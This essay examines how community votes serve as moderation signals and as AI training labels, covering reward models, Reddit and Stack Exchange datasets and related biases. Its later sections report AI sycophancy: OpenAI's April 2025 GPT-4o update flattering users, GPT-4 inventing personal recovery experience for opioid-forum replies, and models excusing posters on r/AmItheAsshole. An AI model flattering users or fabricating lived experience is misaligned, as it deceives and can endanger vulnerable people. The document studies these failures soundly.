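However accurate the predictions are, a moderator still has to decide who belongs on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who selects racist jurors will get racist decisions. A company could also blame a simulated jury for a decision it wanted anyway. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can challenge it. Members should also check the predictions, because simulated jurors can't object when the model gets their views wrong.

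### Does weighting create an elite?

A common objection to all these methods is that they replace a majority with an elite. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* lists social inclusion and shared responsibility among the reasons to keep a simple majority even when another method is more accurate. Sebastian Seung, who helped develop the surprisingly popular rule, told PsyPost that the rule is elitist because it looks for experts, but democratic because anybody could turn out to be one. That defence works less well for karma, because people have to earn it from the existing voters.

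Supporters of weighting can reply that counting every vote equally already gives more influence to a group nobody chose, the most active members, because they vote on far more comments. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members and 100 new comments a week. If 100 members vote on every comment and the other 900 vote on five each, the 100 active members cast 10,000 of the 14,500 votes, or 69%.

But this is a poor argument for karma weighting, because the most active members usually have the most karma too. If their votes counted double, their share of the vote would rise to 82%. Limiting everyone to five votes a week would reduce it to 10%, in line with their share of the membership, but the average comment would get only 50 votes instead of 145. Slashdot's rationing had a similar drawback. Only 28% of comments received any moderation, and nearly half of those received it just once.

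A random jury of regular members usually measures norms better than giving veterans extra votes. A site may still need an entry requirement to keep out fake accounts and passing visitors. Time spent in the community is a safer requirement than karma, because downvotes from A can't disqualify a long-standing member of B.

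## Training AI systems on votes

Developers often train AI systems on votes, which already exist in huge numbers, instead of collecting the ratings that simulated jurors need. The systems then apply the voters' judgments, including their faults, to text that nobody has voted on.

### How a vote becomes a label

A label is the answer a developer wants a model to learn for a given example. For a moderation tool, the label can be whether a post did well or badly in its community. Lambert and colleagues used this kind of label in the Positive Queue, a tool they built for moderators, which has a separate model for each subreddit.

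For a chatbot, the label is usually which of two replies scored higher. Developers first train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a number *r*. They adjust it to fit the labels, typically by assuming that the first reply beats the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

They then train the chatbot to write replies that get high numbers. A site can also use the numbers to rank comments.

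Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. *LLUMI* (2026) does this with Reddit comments to help people write replies in mental-health communities. It also pairs top-scoring human comments with replies written by the model and labels the model's replies as worse, even though nobody has voted on them.

Labeling the higher-scoring comment in each pair as the winner can exaggerate a majority. In the 600/400 forum, 60% of members prefer a comment that only group A likes to one that only group B likes. If randomly chosen members supplied the labels, the reward model's numbers for the two comments would end up ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, apart. But A's comment always has the higher score, so it wins every pair when the labels are based on scores, and training keeps pushing the numbers further apart, just as it would if every member preferred A's comment.

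*VPO* (2024) reduces this problem by using both comments' scores to set how strongly the model should prefer the winner. But the two totals still don't show whether the losing comment's supporters all came from one group.

### From choosing links to judging answers

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose training data for its language model GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company collected 8 million web pages by following Reddit links with a score (karma) of at least 3. It took this as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, "whether educational or funny". EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, an open successor to that collection, kept the threshold but applied it to a link's combined score across all posts of it, which should help pages that went unnoticed when first posted.

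A threshold this low only separates pages that a few people liked from pages that nobody noticed or most voters disliked. It doesn't rank the pages that pass. The main drawback is that Reddit's users decided which parts of the web the model would learn from.

Two years later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used votes to teach models which of two texts was better. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with 8 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a training pair. If the asker accepted the one with 8, it scores 4 and counts as the better answer. This method produced 5.8 million pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better, with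 no stated adjustment for which was posted first.

After this training, the larger models needed fewer purpose-made examples to learn other tasks, such as judging summaries. They did better still when the researchers split up each training pair and labelled one text "good" and the other "bad". With 500 pairs from the new task, this made accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than training on the original pairs. The researchers suspect that the models partly had to unlearn the detailed ranking. If so, the votes gave the models a useful rough idea of good writing, but learning the exact order of preference made it harder to adapt to the new task.

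### A rule against head starts

Comments that appear early have more time to collect votes. Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* tries to remove this advantage from its 385,563 pairs of comments, which come from 18 subreddits. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score appeared later. (One line of the documentation states the rule backwards, but the explanation and the data fields agree on this version.)

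Suppose someone asks r/AskCulinary how to keep basil fresh and gets three answers:

| Answer | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand it in water | 9:00 | 40 |
| Wrap it in a damp towel | 11:00 | 25 |
| Blanch and freeze it | 12:00 | 60 |

The advice about water outscored the advice about the towel, but it was posted two hours earlier, so the rule discards that pair. The advice about freezing outscored both despite being posted last, so the rule keeps those two pairs and labels freezing as the preferred answer. If 1,000 people saw the advice about water and only 600 saw the advice about freezing, freezing earned 10 points per 100 readers and water earned 4, so the total scores understate how much better freezing did.

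The rule is simple and needs no data on page views. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) both still use the dataset.

### What the rule leaves in place

A later comment can still have had more readers. The advice about freezing may have picked up ten quick upvotes and moved to the top of the page, while the advice about water sat near the bottom. The rule prevents a comment from winning because it was posted earlier, but quick upvotes can still make a comment more visible, so some position bias remains.

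Herding remains too, as Stanford NLP acknowledges, because voters could see the scores.

Majority bias remains and may get worse, because the dataset excludes comments with a score below 2. In the 600/400 forum, every comment that only B likes scores −200 and is excluded. The comment that 55% of each group likes is kept, but it is marked as the worse comment when paired with any later comment that only A likes. The training pairs would therefore contain no opinion that only B holds, even as an example of what to avoid.

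The rule also adds a bias, because the preferred comment is always the later one. People who answer late can refer to earlier replies or correct them. A model may learn that phrases like "as others have said" make a comment better, when they only show that it came later.

Larger communities can also dominate the training data. The dataset has 62,888 pairs from r/AskEngineers and only 3,041 from r/AskSocialScience, so a model trained on all of it learns much more about what r/AskEngineers users upvote than about what r/AskSocialScience users do. *PrefPalette* (2025) avoids this by taking 10,000 pairs from each of 680 subreddits, but it still counts the comment with more upvotes in each pair as preferred.

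It is less clear whether developers should discard pairs with similar scores. Stanford NLP suggests using pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other. It found that this, along with a limit of five pairs per post, improved predictions for r/AskCulinary. *WorldPM* (2025), which used Stack Exchange votes, found that pairs only one or two votes apart were as useful as pairs with wider gaps. Both findings could be right, because the first test measured how well a model predicted Reddit votes and the second used separate benchmarks. Developers should test both approaches on their own task.

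### Can models learn what a community values?

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise comments that a community rewards. It used 75,000 comments posted in 15 subreddits in 2016 and 2017. Half scored in the top 5% of their subreddit and half in the bottom 70%. The table shows each method's AUC, the chance that the method ranks a high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one.

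| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Rank comments from least to most toxic | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, shown only the comment | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also shown a description of the subreddit and the comment it replied to | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on votes and shown the same information | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on votes from all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

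Small models trained on votes did better than a much larger model given only instructions. The researchers conclude that platforms should train a separate model for each community, but their results support this only modestly, since separate training improved ModernBERT's score by just 0.01.

Language models given basic instructions missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had rewarded. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

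The 80% figure is partly a result of how the question was worded. The instructions asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the comments in the test were. A model that followed the wording and said yes to only 5% of them would miss at least 90% of the high-scoring ones. The models given instructions also answered only yes or no, which tends to produce a lower AUC than a graded score. The test used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, so newer models may do better.

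A higher AUC would show that a model predicts scores better, not that it understands norms. Models trained on votes did best on the political subreddits, possibly because the side a comment takes there is a strong clue to its score. If so, the models did well partly by learning which side is in the majority. The study didn't test this, but a developer could by checking whether the model predicts scores equally accurately for each side's comments and whether it gives similar ratings to equally careful arguments from both sides.

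A system's selections can also differ from what voters favour. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI search tool Reddit Answers, therefore analyses the kinds of language voters reward separately from the kinds the tool selects.

### When an AI follows a norm meant for people

Even if votes reveal a norm correctly, an AI system may be wrong to follow it. In the opioid recovery subreddits that Mittal and colleagues studied, votes favoured people who shared their own experience of recovery. The researchers combined such norms with the subreddits' written rules and with norms from 61 earlier papers. They had GPT-4 reply to posts asking for support, drawn from a collection of 17,341, and used another language model to check the replies against each norm.

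About 30% of the replies claimed personal experience. One told a person who wanted to stop taking Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself". Such a reply from a human can comfort the person and gives them a reason to trust the advice, but from an AI it is a lie, and a dangerous one if it includes a made-up story about what dose worked. About 35% of the replies broke the norm against telling people what to take or do, and only 5% cited a source.

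The 30% figure may be too high, because the checking model sometimes mistook phrases like "I completely understand your frustration" for claims of experience. The instructions also asked for a reply that could be posted on the subreddit, which may have encouraged GPT-4 to write as a member. The researchers didn't train GPT-4 on these votes, so the study doesn't show what such training would do. If a developer did train a model on them, the labels would favour replies with personal stories, which the model would have to invent. The developer would have to remove comments with personal stories from the training data or penalise invented experience separately.

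### Thumbs up for flattery

ChatGPT users can give its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used these ratings as an additional reward in training. The updated model flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the ratings as one of several likely causes. Other changes involved the model's memory of earlier conversations and the use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company published no figures on how much the ratings contributed.

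Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the trial and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The problem arose because people were rating replies about themselves. On a forum, most people who vote on a piece of advice aren't the person it criticises, but in a private chat the only voter may be the person being criticised, who least wants to hear it. Hiding scores or shuffling replies wouldn't have prevented this, because people rated replies in their own conversations, with no crowd to follow and no ranked page.

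In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between approval and good advice in two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants were randomly assigned flattering or more critical AI responses about a conflict with another person, which was hypothetical in one experiment and from their own lives in the other. They rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. But those who got them were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in the hypothetical case and 10% in the real one. A model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter, even though the ratings were honest and independent.

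### Reddit's verdict as the right answer

To measure how much AI models flatter users, researchers need cases in which they know that the user is at fault. Several have used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where members vote on who behaved badly. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, describe the top comment on a post as "a proxy for ground truth". They used 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 in which it cleared them. On average, eight models cleared 42% of the posters whom the top comment had blamed. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top comment blamed the poster, while GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up.

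In their later study, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts with a verdict of "You're the Asshole" and found that the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers compare this with a human rate of 0%, but that rate is zero only because they chose posts that Reddit had condemned. A new group of people would also side with some of the posters, so asking such a group to judge the same posts without seeing the verdict would give a fairer comparison.

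The 51% could also reflect poor judgment rather than flattery, since a model that answered at random would side with the author half the time. The posts with cleared authors in the earlier study help distinguish the two, because a flattering model should rarely blame those authors, while a model answering at random would blame many of them.

Using the verdict as the right answer assumes that the winning label represents a consensus, but a label that wins by 520 votes to 480 becomes the same "You're the Asshole" as one that wins by 990 to 10. Using the verdict this way also assumes that people voted independently, though they could read earlier judgments. It further assumes that Reddit's users are a suitable moral authority for everyone who uses the model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the top-voted replies in another part of their study probably reflect American norms. They say they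 want to measure how common flattery is, not to define how a model should behave.

That is a reasonable use of the verdicts, because a few wrong ones matter little when a model sides with authors across thousands of posts. Training a model to reproduce the verdicts would be riskier, since it would also learn the mistakes and the narrow majorities.

Two studies that use posts from the subreddit make more allowance for uncertainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lets models answer that everyone is at fault, that nobody is, or that the post gives too little information. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) has a "mixed" category for replies that don't take a side. Researchers could make the same allowance in the Reddit verdicts they compare with models' answers by recording each label's share of the votes.

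### A checklist for vote data

Before training or testing a model on votes, a developer should find out:

1. **Who voted?** Compare the voters with the people the model will serve, and note whether they were judging advice to themselves or to somebody else. The Stanford dataset records scores but not voters, so nobody can check this from the data alone.
2. **When did they vote?** Posting times are enough for the Stanford rule. Correcting for herding requires the time of each vote. Old votes may also reflect norms that a community has since changed.
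3. **What did they see?** Record whether scores were visible, where each item appeared and how many people saw it. If nobody kept this information, collect some independent judgments and test the model on those as well as on the votes.
4. **Which comments had moderators removed?** *VASTU* leaves them out, as many datasets do. A model trained only on the remaining comments has no examples of a popular joke that broke the rules, so it may recommend one. Where the text survives, keep the removal as a separate label from the score.
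5. **Does the data preserve disagreement between groups?** Store each group's approval rate instead of a single winner. A developer can then decide how to weigh the groups, and change that decision later without collecting the votes again.
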